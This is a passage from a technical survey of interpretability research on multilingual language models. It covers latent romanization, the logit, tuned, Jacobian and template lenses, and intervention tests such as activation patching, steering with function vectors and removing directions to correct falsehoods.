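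A study of Serbian shows how much a baseline can matter. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic script, and Gemma's tokenizer produces entirely different tokens for the two. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features active for the same sentence in each script. The overlap (features active in both cases divided by features active in either) averaged 0.58 across five Gemma 3 models. It was still 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts, so almost half of the overlap did not depend on the particular sentence.

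Chance matches probably don't explain all of the RomanLens results, because the latent fraction rises far more from the first token to the last than the difference between 4% and 8% would suggest. But the lens may show more loose letters and fragments towards the end of a word, which would produce more chance matches there.

### Romanized inputs and outputs

The first of two other experiments in RomanLens used activation patching to compare how Gemma-2-9B encodes the meaning of native and romanized input. The team took the states at the last token of a Hindi word, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters. They inserted these states into a prompt for translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian, then measured the probability of the Hindi word's Italian translation.

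The results for the two scripts were nearly identical at every layer. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0006. The divergence was 0.001 when the team averaged states from several Indian languages.

The model can therefore extract a word's meaning about equally well from either script. The states may still differ between scripts, because two different states can lead to the same translation. This is also not direct evidence about latent romanization, which concerns how the model writes a word rather than how it reads one.

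In the second experiment, the models translated French words into Indian languages, once in native script and once in Latin letters. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, native-script tokens began to appear in the lens around layer 40, and romanized ones appeared one or two layers earlier. For "flower" in Malayalam, the early tokens included "push" (the beginning of "pushpam") and "poo" (another word for flower). Romanized tokens also appeared earlier in Llama-2-13B, by a similar margin.

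The scoring may explain part of this lead. The team summed over all tokens that could begin the word or a synonym, and there are more of these tokens in Latin script than in Malayalam script. The lead also fits the finding by Qian and Scherrer that Gemma-3-4B settles on Latin script earlier than on Cyrillic or Chinese. Neither explanation requires the model to go through a Latin spelling when it writes in Malayalam script.

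### Latent romanization in transliteration

Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same count to transliteration, which changes a word's script but not its language. They hypothesize that Latin script has a privileged role inside language models. Five models (Llama-2-13B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Aya-Expanse models) converted about 130 Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script, and the team repeated the test with Greek words.

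Romanized tokens appeared for all five target scripts, and more often than in the RomanLens tasks. For instance, when Llama-2-13B wrote the Hindi word for "rain" in Cyrillic, the lens showed "bar" and "ari" before the model produced "бариш" (barish), even though neither the input nor the output used Latin letters.

A higher rate is to be expected because transliteration requires the model to work out which letters correspond, so it would need information about the word's sounds or spelling even if it never used a Latin form. The paper doesn't report a control with mismatched words either. The comparison with RomanLens is also inexact because the models differ and the paper defines a match in two ways. The main text requires the romanized token to be the lens's top prediction, while the appendix formula requires only a probability above 0.1.

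### Steering the script

Gurgurov and colleagues also steered models with the opposite of the vector that makes them write in Latin script. This opposite vector switched romanized Hindi and Arabic into their native scripts, and in Llama-3.1-8B it worked more reliably and at lower strengths than the original.

When the team applied the direction to languages that normally use Latin script, the output did not shift towards a single script. Some Polish output shifted towards Cyrillic, some Indonesian towards Thai and some French towards Arabic. The team concludes that the direction separates Latin from non-Latin script in general but does not determine which non-Latin script appears.

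In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier separated native-script from romanized sentences with close to chance accuracy in the early layers and nearly perfect accuracy in the late ones.

### Attention heads that choose the script

To find out which components determine the script, the team examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They used 50 pairs of Hindi sentences, each with one version in Devanagari and one in Latin letters. They replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output from the other version and measured how much the model's preference between the scripts changed.

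In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a few heads had a large effect in favour of Devanagari. Of the five strongest, two were in layer 30 and the others were in layers 20, 24 and 26. Many heads had small effects in the other direction, but none stood out.

The team then patched the five heads while the model answered 70 new prompts and measured how often the output changed script. They also tested the effect of zeroing the outputs of the top ten heads.

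| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads patched at the first token | 36% | 4% |
| Five heads patched at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Five random heads patched | 0% | 0% |
| Ten heads set to zero | 0% | 20% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the heads influence the script throughout the answer, not only at the start. Patching just the top two or three heads mostly failed.

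The heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most tests with Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, using states from each language. The results were weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because more than ten heads are involved.

This is good causal evidence that a few late heads can control script choice, at least in the smaller models. It doesn't show whether the model first represents a word in Latin letters, because none of the interventions changes a romanized state to measure its effect on the native spelling. If the model needed such a state to write "darwaza" in Devanagari, removing the direction that vocabulary projection decodes as "aza" should cause more spelling errors than removing an unrelated direction of the same size.

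Setting the heads to zero comes closest to such a test. If these heads converted a Latin spelling into Devanagari, the model should write Latin letters without them. It did so for 20% of the prompts and kept writing Devanagari for the rest. Gurgurov and colleagues see the 20% as a sign that Latin script is the model's default, and suggest that other components compensate in the remaining cases.

### A romanized stage or the nearest tokens

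One explanation for latent romanization is that the model first forms a representation based on sounds or Latin spelling, then converts it into the native script. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, describes the romanized tokens as phonetic approximations that act as an intermediate step toward the output, but calls the observation "nascent".

Alternatively, the state may not encode a script, and Latin pieces may just be the closest tokens in the vocabulary. A single Latin token can cover several sounds, while a Devanagari token in Llama-2 covers only one letter. A state that represents the rest of a word may therefore match a Latin token best.

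Suppose a model has written "darwa" in Devanagari and has "za" left to write. Its state has three coordinates: one for script (negative for Latin, positive for Devanagari), one for the sound "z" and one for the "a" that follows. The output rows are (−1, 2, 2) for "za", (−1, 2, 0) for "z" and (1, 2, 0) for the Devanagari letter ज.

| State | Coordinates | Score of "za" | Score of "z" | Score of ज |
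|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | (−1, 2, 2) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| No script | (0, 2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| No script, after late heads add Devanagari | (3, 2, 2) | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The lens ranks "za" first for both the Latin state and the state without a script. From the state without a script, late heads that add a preference for Devanagari then bring ज to the top, so the lens shows a Latin spelling followed by a native one even though the model never had a Latin stage.

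Some evidence suggests that text-only models represent sounds. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear classifier to identify the sounds in English words from Llama-3.2-1B's token embeddings. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for random embeddings. They also found an attention head that matters for rhyming. When they applied the logit lens to its output, the top tokens included an Arabic "sh" for "plush", a Hindi "een" for "clean" and a Japanese "bu" for "grab".

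If the state before a Hindi word were similarly based on sound, the lens might show pieces in several scripts. RomanLens counted only Latin ones, so it can't distinguish a representation of sounds from one of Latin spellings. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) notes that text-only models have to infer sounds from spelling, so representations of sound and spelling may be closely connected.

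One RomanLens example fits a word's Latin spelling better than its pronunciation. When Llama-2-13B generated the Greek word αγάπη ("love"), the lens showed "ape", "pe" and "e". Modern Greek speakers pronounce the last vowel as "i", so these pieces follow the traditional Latin spelling "agape", which also occurs in English text. This is only one word, so a larger set of words whose spelling and pronunciation differ would be a useful test.

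Script and sound are easier to separate in a speech model. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) added a script direction to the states of Whisper, which transcribes audio. This made Whisper write Italian in Cyrillic, for example, with spellings that tended to follow the pronunciation. But Whisper's input is audio, so the result doesn't show that text-only models would do the same.

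The evidence on whether states contain a script is mixed. Karne's result suggests that representations depend little on script, especially in larger models. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Changing the script also altered the active features slightly less than paraphrasing the sentence did.

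Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much less overlap. They identified sets of MLP neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the sets found for native-script and romanized text typically had an overlap below 0.3, and the sets for romanized text and English had almost none. This is evidence against a romanized representation shared by all scripts.

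Verma and colleagues selected language-specific units, which are more likely to depend on script, whereas Karne compared all active features. Automatically romanized Hindi or Chinese may also be less familiar to a model than Serbian in Latin script, which is in everyday use. Both studies concern the text a model reads, so neither directly tests the states that precede non-Latin output.

Research on romanized training data gives some indirect support to the idea that available tokens matter. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small multilingual models on text in its original script, in Latin letters, in phonetic symbols or in a cipher that removes shared sounds. Romanized text gave the best results in seven of eight settings. For recognizing names, results with phonetic symbols and the cipher didn't differ significantly. The team attributes romanization's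 advantage more to longer tokens shared across languages than to shared sounds.

The nearest-token explanation is simpler because it accounts for Latin pieces in the lens without assuming a separate conversion step. It may be incomplete, since setting the script heads to zero switched some outputs from Devanagari to Latin but none from Latin to Devanagari. A state with little script information and a slight bias towards Latin would fit both the lens readings and the interventions.

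## Corrected readouts: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The plain logit lens decodes an intermediate state as if the remaining layers did nothing. Those layers change the state substantially, so the plain lens can give a wrong reading. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens account for the later layers by multiplying the state by a matrix before decoding it. They derive this matrix in different ways and can return different words for the same state.

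### Where the plain lens breaks down

The plain lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it fails on several other models. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in OPT-125M, the top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. Both models have tied embeddings, which give the current token a high score at the start. But GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, so tying can't be the only cause. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, readable predictions appeared only from layer 21, even when the readout included the model's last layer.

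The plain lens can also be biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each token's lens probability over a large text and comparing the averages with those of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. A token that keeps appearing in plain lens readings may therefore reflect the lens more than the hidden states.

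One likely cause is that the updates later layers make to the state don't average to zero, and the plain lens leaves out that average. Another is that the coordinates themselves change with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two coordinates with extremely large variance first appear at layer 4.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

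tuned lens(h) = U · norm(A h + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and b stands in for what later layers add on average. Training starts with the plain lens (A leaves the state unchanged and b is zero) and adjusts A and b while the model stays fixed. The goal is to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction p and the lens prediction q:

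KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything about the next word that isn't reflected in the model's prediction.

The tuned lens was much less biased than the plain lens and predicted the next token better in all the model families tested. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether it relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens output, then removed them from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens output and its effect on the model's output was 0.89. The lens therefore uses directions that matter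 for the model's output, but this doesn't show that its tokens describe what the layer has computed so far.

### How matching the output can hide an intermediate state

A lens trained to match the final output can learn to predict what later layers will add. In an invented example that extends the earlier one about the word "flower", a model is translating into Chinese, and its state at a middle layer is (−1, 3, 1). The first coordinate is negative for English and positive for Chinese, the second represents a flower, and the third indicates that the prompt asks for Chinese.

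Later attention heads detect the request for Chinese elsewhere in the prompt and add 4 to the first coordinate. They don't use the third coordinate at this position, so changing it would have no effect. But in the fitting text, the third coordinate is 1 whenever the heads add 4, and 0 otherwise. The tuned lens can therefore match the final output by adding four times the third coordinate to the first. The output rows are (−1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (2, 1, 0) for its Chinese translation, 花.

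| Readout | Vector decoded | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lens at the middle layer | (−1, 3, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Tuned lens at the middle layer | (3, 3, 1) | 3 | 9 |
| Final state | (3, 3, 1) | 3 | 9 |

The tuned lens correctly predicts the output but doesn't show that the middle-layer state is still closer to English. Wendler et al. and Saji et al. avoided it for this reason.

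Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They gave the model a prompt whose answer was "red" and which required it to identify Mars first. The tuned lens showed "red" as its top token from 38% of the model's depth onward, while the plain lens showed "Mars" before "red". "Mars" appeared in some of the tuned lens lists, but at lower ranks.

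In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix A had almost no effect. When the team removed b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the plain lens. Its better predictions in these layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every input and can improve predictions simply by favouring frequent tokens.

### Tuned lenses on neuron weights

Belrose and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to the weights of Pythia 125M. They measured the coherence of each list of top tokens by averaging the similarity between its tokens in a separate set of word embeddings. They then compared the results with those for randomly shuffled weights.

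| Weights | Lens | Real | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Plain | 0.0864 | 0.0689 | 0.0175 |
| Input weights | Tuned | 0.1564 | 0.1262 | 0.0302 |
| Value vectors | Plain | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.0108 |
| Value vectors | Tuned | 0.1630 | 0.1532 | 0.0098 |

Compared with the plain lens, the tuned lens increases the gap between real and random weights for input weights but slightly reduces it for value vectors, although the paper concludes that the increase is consistent. The tuned lens also about doubled the coherence of the lists from random weights, so a coherent list is weaker evidence when it comes from a tuned lens. In preliminary tests on larger models, both lenses performed poorly on weights.

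The constant b may explain why the random lists were so coherent. If an analyst adds b to a short weight vector, b can dominate the result and pull every list towards the same tokens. But b is irrelevant to what a neuron contributes. When a neuron changes the state from h to h + mv, b is present both before and after, so it cancels out. Ignoring the rescaling in the normalization, the tuned lens scores for a value vector should therefore be:

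scores(v) = U · (γ ⊙ A v)

### A tuned lens for Indian languages

In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) fitted a tuned lens to Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model for Indian languages. The fitting data covered Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and English, but Nepali made up 52% of the rows and Punjabi only 1%. The abstract describes the lens as adjusting states for each target language, but at each layer the method uses one affine map for all the languages.

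The team tested the lens on a translated multiple-choice exam, with 215 to 277 questions in each language except Punjabi. They measured agreement, the share of positions where the lens's top token matched that of the model's final layer. With the plain lens, agreement stayed below 2% up to layer 15 for most of the Indian languages and rose substantially only after layer 20. With Indic-TunedLens, agreement at layer 1 was 13% for English, 11% for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati. In layers 5 to 20, it was 3% to 6% for the Indian languages.

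The gains for Bengali, Nepali and Hindi were largest in layers 1 to 4, at 4 to 6 percentage points. Panchal and colleagues suggest that the model analyses word structure in these layers. The constant b could also explain the gains, as it did in the early layers of Claude. Or the lens may have learned which tokens often follow the current one. Either would help explain why agreement was higher at layer 1 than in the middle layers, which would be surprising if agreement measured how far the model had worked out the meaning of the text. Testing a lens that uses only b would show how much of the gain depends on the state.

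Agreement for the plain lens peaked at layer 27 and then dropped sharply at the final layer, where it should be 100% because the lens repeats the model's own output step. This also suggests a problem with the measurement. The code may have normalized the final state twice, or the score may measure something other than what the paper describes.

The Indic-TunedLens paper argues that lenses designed for English fail on Indian languages, but its scores compare Indic-TunedLens only with the plain lens, which isn't fitted to any language. The English-centred tuned lens appears only in a heatmap for one Hindi question about economics, where its uncertainty is high and irregular across the layers. One example can't establish how much the language of the fitting text matters.

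Even a large gain in agreement wouldn't show what the middle layers represent. If Sarvam-1 turned an English-like state into Hindi in its last layers, a perfectly tuned lens would still show Hindi at every layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find words that a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculate a matrix J:

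J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the state at position t of that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same or a later position t′. The derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. It describes how each coordinate of the final state responds to a small change in each coordinate of the earlier one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data. The readout is then:

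Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

If J leaves the state unchanged, this is the plain lens. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant.

Averaging over many texts is meant to separate the word a direction represents from the direction's effects in one particular prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction raises the probability of "8". In most other texts, the same change mainly makes the model more likely to mention spiders. The average therefore keeps the effect on "spider" and largely removes the effect on "8".

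Derivatives also exclude correlations that have no causal effect. In the flower example, the third coordinate predicts what the later heads will add, but changing it has no effect. A derivative at that position gives it no weight, so the Jacobian lens would score "flower" at 7 and 花 at 1, like the plain lens.

### Reading a value vector with the Jacobian lens

Suppose a neuron adds m × v to the state at position t. If m is small, the final state at position t′ changes by approximately m times the derivative times v. Averaging over texts and positions gives the Jacobian lens scores for the value vector:

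scores(v) = U · (γ ⊙ J v)

The matrix J here is the one for the residual stream just after the neuron's MLP. With two later blocks and a single position, the Jacobian lens averages the four terms of Query Lens over many texts:

J v = v + average(J₁v) + average(J₂v) + average(J₂J₁v)

The full Jacobian lens also includes effects on later positions, which reach them through attention.

Suppose that later layers add twice the first coordinate of the value vector v = (2, −1) from the coffee-and-tea example to its second coordinate in half of the fitting texts, and leave it unchanged in the other half. The vector then reaches the output as (2, 3) or (2, −1), and the average is (2, 1).

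| Token | No response | With response | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| tea | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| the | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| snow | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| ice | −5 | −1 | −3 |

The Jacobian lens ranks "tea" first, although the neuron promotes "coffee" more in half of the texts. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If the later layers subtracted the same amount in the second half of the texts instead of doing nothing, the average would be v and the Jacobian lens would return the plain list.

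The average covers every position in the fitting text, including those where the neuron is inactive. For a neuron that activates only on Hindi, a lens fitted mostly on English would mainly describe how later layers respond to the value vector in English text. Averaging only over positions where the neuron is active would fix this but require a separate calculation for each neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the method can read the weights of MLP neurons, but their examples use other components. Of these, transcoder features are the most similar to neurons. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer using units that are rarely active. Each unit has input and output directions, much like a neuron.

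One feature's input list contained words for "water" in several languages along with common French words, while its output list was mostly "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The feature therefore seems to help the model write the French word for water. Another feature seems to help the model start the word "jeu" (game). Its output list contained "j" in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic script. French uses only Latin script, so the tokens in the other four scripts don't indicate which script the model will write. An analyst who saw only the Devanagari token might wrongly connect the feature with Hindi.

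### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how high each lens ranked this word at its best layer, and how well each lens predicted the model's next token.

| Lens | Finding the intermediate word | Predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
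| Plain | second | second in most layers |
| Tuned | worst | best |
| Jacobian | best | worst in most layers |

The Jacobian lens found the intermediate word most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens found almost none of the intermediate words in the association and poetry sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break and predicting it correctly gives no information about the intermediate word.

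On the two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's prediction about twice as much as removing the corresponding plain or tuned lens direction.

These results favour the Jacobian lens for finding words that a model uses but doesn't output, but they come from the team that developed it, and all the intermediate words were single tokens. The advantage was clearest in the early-middle layers, because the plain and Jacobian lenses converged later in the model. In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens was also mostly unreadable.

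A token may also appear in the readout without being used for the current task. When Claude read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" direction changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish.

### Replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with two collaborators to reproduce several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using a lens fitted on only 25 texts.

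They also found something new that bears on how to interpret a token's language. When the model read ambiguous English, such as a phrase that looks like prose until a line break suggests it is poetry, the lens sometimes showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". In preliminary tests, steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at resolving the ambiguity.

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these Chinese phrases, whereas the English equivalents take several. Nanda suspects that other models represent the same idea but have no single token that could reveal it. If so, the Chinese tokens may be the only entries in Qwen's vocabulary that express the idea, and their appearance doesn't show that Qwen thinks about the sentence in Chinese.

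An independent test on GPT-2 had much less favourable results. It used 60 prompts and measured the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own next-token prediction. The Jacobian lens did better than the plain lens in none of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and in one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a single rank.

This result doesn't contradict the main claim of Gurnee and colleagues, because they also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token. The test didn't measure whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate words, and it used GPT-2, on which the plain lens works unusually well.

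The same test also measured how well the lenses predicted tokens up to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance. This result is harder to dismiss because J includes effects on later positions, which might be expected to give it an advantage. The test is still indirect, however, because the words that come next in ordinary text are often not the ones the current state represents.

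The results also depended heavily on how the Jacobian lens was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its average rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to about 400, though the plain lens still did far better. It is still unclear whether the Jacobian lens helps with small models. A better test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and that require a known intermediate step.

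### The languages in the fitting text

The plain lens needs no fitting, but the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are fitted on text, and the mix of languages in that text can affect their readouts. For example, BLOOM's training data covers dozens of languages, but Belrose and colleagues fitted its tuned lens on the Pile, which is mostly English, because BLOOM's own validation data wasn't public.

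For the Jacobian lens, the fitting text could make a language-neutral concept look English. Suppose that strengthening a concept's direction raises the logit of the English word by 4 in English texts and the logit of the Hindi word by 4 in Hindi texts, with no effect on the other word. The average effect then depends on the share of each language:

| Fitting text | Score of the English word | Score of the Hindi word |
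|---|---|---|
| 95% English, 5% Hindi | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Half English, half Hindi | 2 | 2 |
| All Hindi | 0 | 4 |

The direction and the model are the same in every row. A lens fitted on mostly English text strongly favours the English word, even when the model is reading Hindi and about to write the Hindi word.

In one multilingual example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the answer, 大. When the team swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They interpret this as a sign that the model, in some sense, thinks in English.

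The swap shows that the directions affect the Chinese answer, but their English labels come from the lens. The result could be the same if the directions represented size and length in a language-neutral way and the lens were fitted on mostly English text. Nanda also suggests that English tokens may have longer output rows.

Fitting separate lenses on English, Chinese and Hindi text and applying them to the same states would test whether the language of the top tokens depends on the fitting text. If it did, that language would reflect the lens more than the state. The test should need fairly little text, because in Anthropic's tests ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the other two. Gurnee and colleagues restricted the fitting text in various ways and saw no meaningful improvement, but they measured how well the lens found intermediate words.

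### Still one token at a time

All three lenses still use the unembedding matrix, which has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In a text about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext" (probably the start of "extortion"), and for photosynthesis the closest token it showed was "phot".

The tokens also describe only a small part of the state. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 Jacobian lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers and together account for less than 10% of the variation in the states. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the number of separate ideas is probably lower, because several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene.

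Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens to read whole words. For each word on a list of about 12,700, a language model writes short passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. The team averages the model's states at the end of these passages and calculates the direction that best separates them from the states for other words. This direction replaces an output row.

On 126 questions whose intermediate concept had one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse as the number of tokens increased, and averaging its scores over a word's pieces didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It needs passages rather than an output row, so in principle it could also work for Hindi words that have no token of their own.

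The template lens shares some of the tuned lens's problems. It learns which states come before a word, so it sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the intermediate step. Some words also appeared near the top of many lists for no apparent reason, and the team had to filter them out. An analyst has to choose the words in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each one.

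## Testing a vocabulary reading by intervention

A list of top tokens can describe a vector correctly and still mislead an analyst, because the model may not use what those tokens refer to. Three claims about a vector are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The vector contains information about water | A lens or a trained classifier finds "water" in new examples, and finds a plausible wrong word such as "milk" much less often |
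| Changing the vector changes the output | Adding or swapping a direction shifts the output towards "water", and a random change of the same size doesn't |
| The vector does this work in normal operation | Removing the vector's usual contribution, or replacing it with one from another ordinary run, changes the answer as predicted |

None of these claims implies the next. A model can contain information that it doesn't use for the task, and an artificial change can have effects that the model's own states never have.

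Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) give an example of an artificial effect in *MicroLens*. They took the output matrix's row for an arbitrary answer, scaled it to the length of the state, and added it at the last token of a prompt. From layer 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task, this made Gemma-3-4B give that answer in at least 90% of cases. The residual stream carries the added row almost unchanged to the matrix it came from, so the result is weak evidence of what the model normally does.

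### The same word at two positions

Zahedi and colleagues also gave the model prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city name, the Jacobian lens typically showed the state (here Texas) among its top five tokens from layer 7. At the last token of the prompt, "Texas" appeared from layer 23, a few layers before "Austin".

To test whether the model uses "Texas", the team replaced it with "California" by removing the state vector's component along the "Texas" direction and adding four times as much along the "California" direction. At the city name, such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token, they did so in at most 8%, and in the Dallas example the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". The word is readable at both positions, and changing it has an effect at both, but the model seems to compute the capital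 from the copy at the city name.

The factor of four makes the added direction stronger than the one it replaces, so the swap alone is weak evidence about normal operation. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about Oakland avoids this problem. Copying it at the city name changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying it at the last token changed the answer from layer 25. Copying doesn't show which part of the vector mattered, so the two tests complement each other.

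A failed swap is also hard to interpret. When the model translated English words into French, swapping one English word for another succeeded in 7% of pairs with logit lens directions and 1% with Jacobian lens directions. Copying the whole vector succeeded in 88%, so the vector contained the information, but neither direction captured it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian lens, which averages over many contexts, works poorly for words with several senses. They tested only single-token words, not words that the tokenizer splits.

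### Function vectors

The opposite case is a vector that changes the output even though no lens can decode the answer from it. Nadaf (2026) studied this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* using function vectors, which represent a task. To compute one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the states at the last token of prompts that contained five worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the result to the model's state on a new prompt often makes the model perform the task.

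The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into Spanish, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of answers were correct at the best layer and strength. For most tasks, the lens counted as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among its top ten in more than 10% of cases. The table shows the number of combinations of task and model.

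| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% with the best prompt wording, while the lens recovered the capital in at most 5.6% of cases. But the lens was applied to states from runs without steering, in which the model named only 8% of the capitals correctly, so there may have been little for the lens to recover.

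Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens found the colours of objects in about 92% of cases after steering, compared with 1% before. But in Llama, it still found at most 7.8% of capitals after steering.

The scoring may explain much of the remaining gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens had to show it as the next token. At the last layer, the lens repeats the model's own output step, so it would have shown any capital the model was about to write next. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the lens was scored on the letter without a preceding space. After a prompt such as "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally write the letter with a space, which is a different token. This task had the largest gap, with 96% for steering and 4.7% for the lens in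 the instruction-tuned Llama.

Nadaf then tried a simplified tuned lens, which made the answer readable in only one of 14 cases (Nadaf reports 14 cases here but 10 in the main comparison). This lens is diagonal, so it can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't move information between coordinates. Suppose a middle layer represents "Paris" in its second coordinate, while the output row for "Paris" is (1, 0). Rescaling the second coordinate doesn't affect the score, but a full tuned lens could copy that coordinate into the first. The diagonal lens's failure therefore rules out only differences in scale and offset, although Nadaf describes the design as conservative and treats the failure as ruling out a difference in coordinates.

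A small neural network trained to find the answers did better, succeeding in five of the ten cases. Nadaf compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. For object colours, the first network had the correct colour in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well. There were only about eight colours, so a network could succeed without learning anything about the objects.

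Even function vectors with a steering accuracy above 90% had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top fifty tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. In the country-capital task, the same vector is used for every country, so it can't promote one particular capital, but it could have promoted capitals in general. Steering worked best many layers before answers became readable, so later layers could still turn the vector into an answer. A neuron with an unreadable token list may likewise have an important function through its effect on later layers.

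### Reading the truth and removing a falsehood

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared reading with intervention in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English. They wrote Italian prompts containing false statements about 25 facts, such as one that asked for the population of London, "capital of France". The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of 125 prompts, mostly when the question was about something else.

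For these 29 errors, the team checked whether the true name, such as "Paris", was among a lens's top ten tokens in layers 19 to 29. They also trained a linear probe on 640 other prompts to distinguish true statements from false ones. In a separate test, they removed a direction from the model's states on the 25 prompts where the Jacobian lens had revealed the true name. They removed the direction of the false name when testing the two lenses, and the direction that separates true from false when testing the probe.

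| Method | Truth detected (of 29) | Answers corrected by removing the direction (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 21 | 12 |
| Linear probe | 14 | 0 |

An automatic check identified the corrections in the table. Human annotators confirmed 11 of the 13 for the Jacobian lens and found that three answers had become worse. Removing a random direction corrected no answers.

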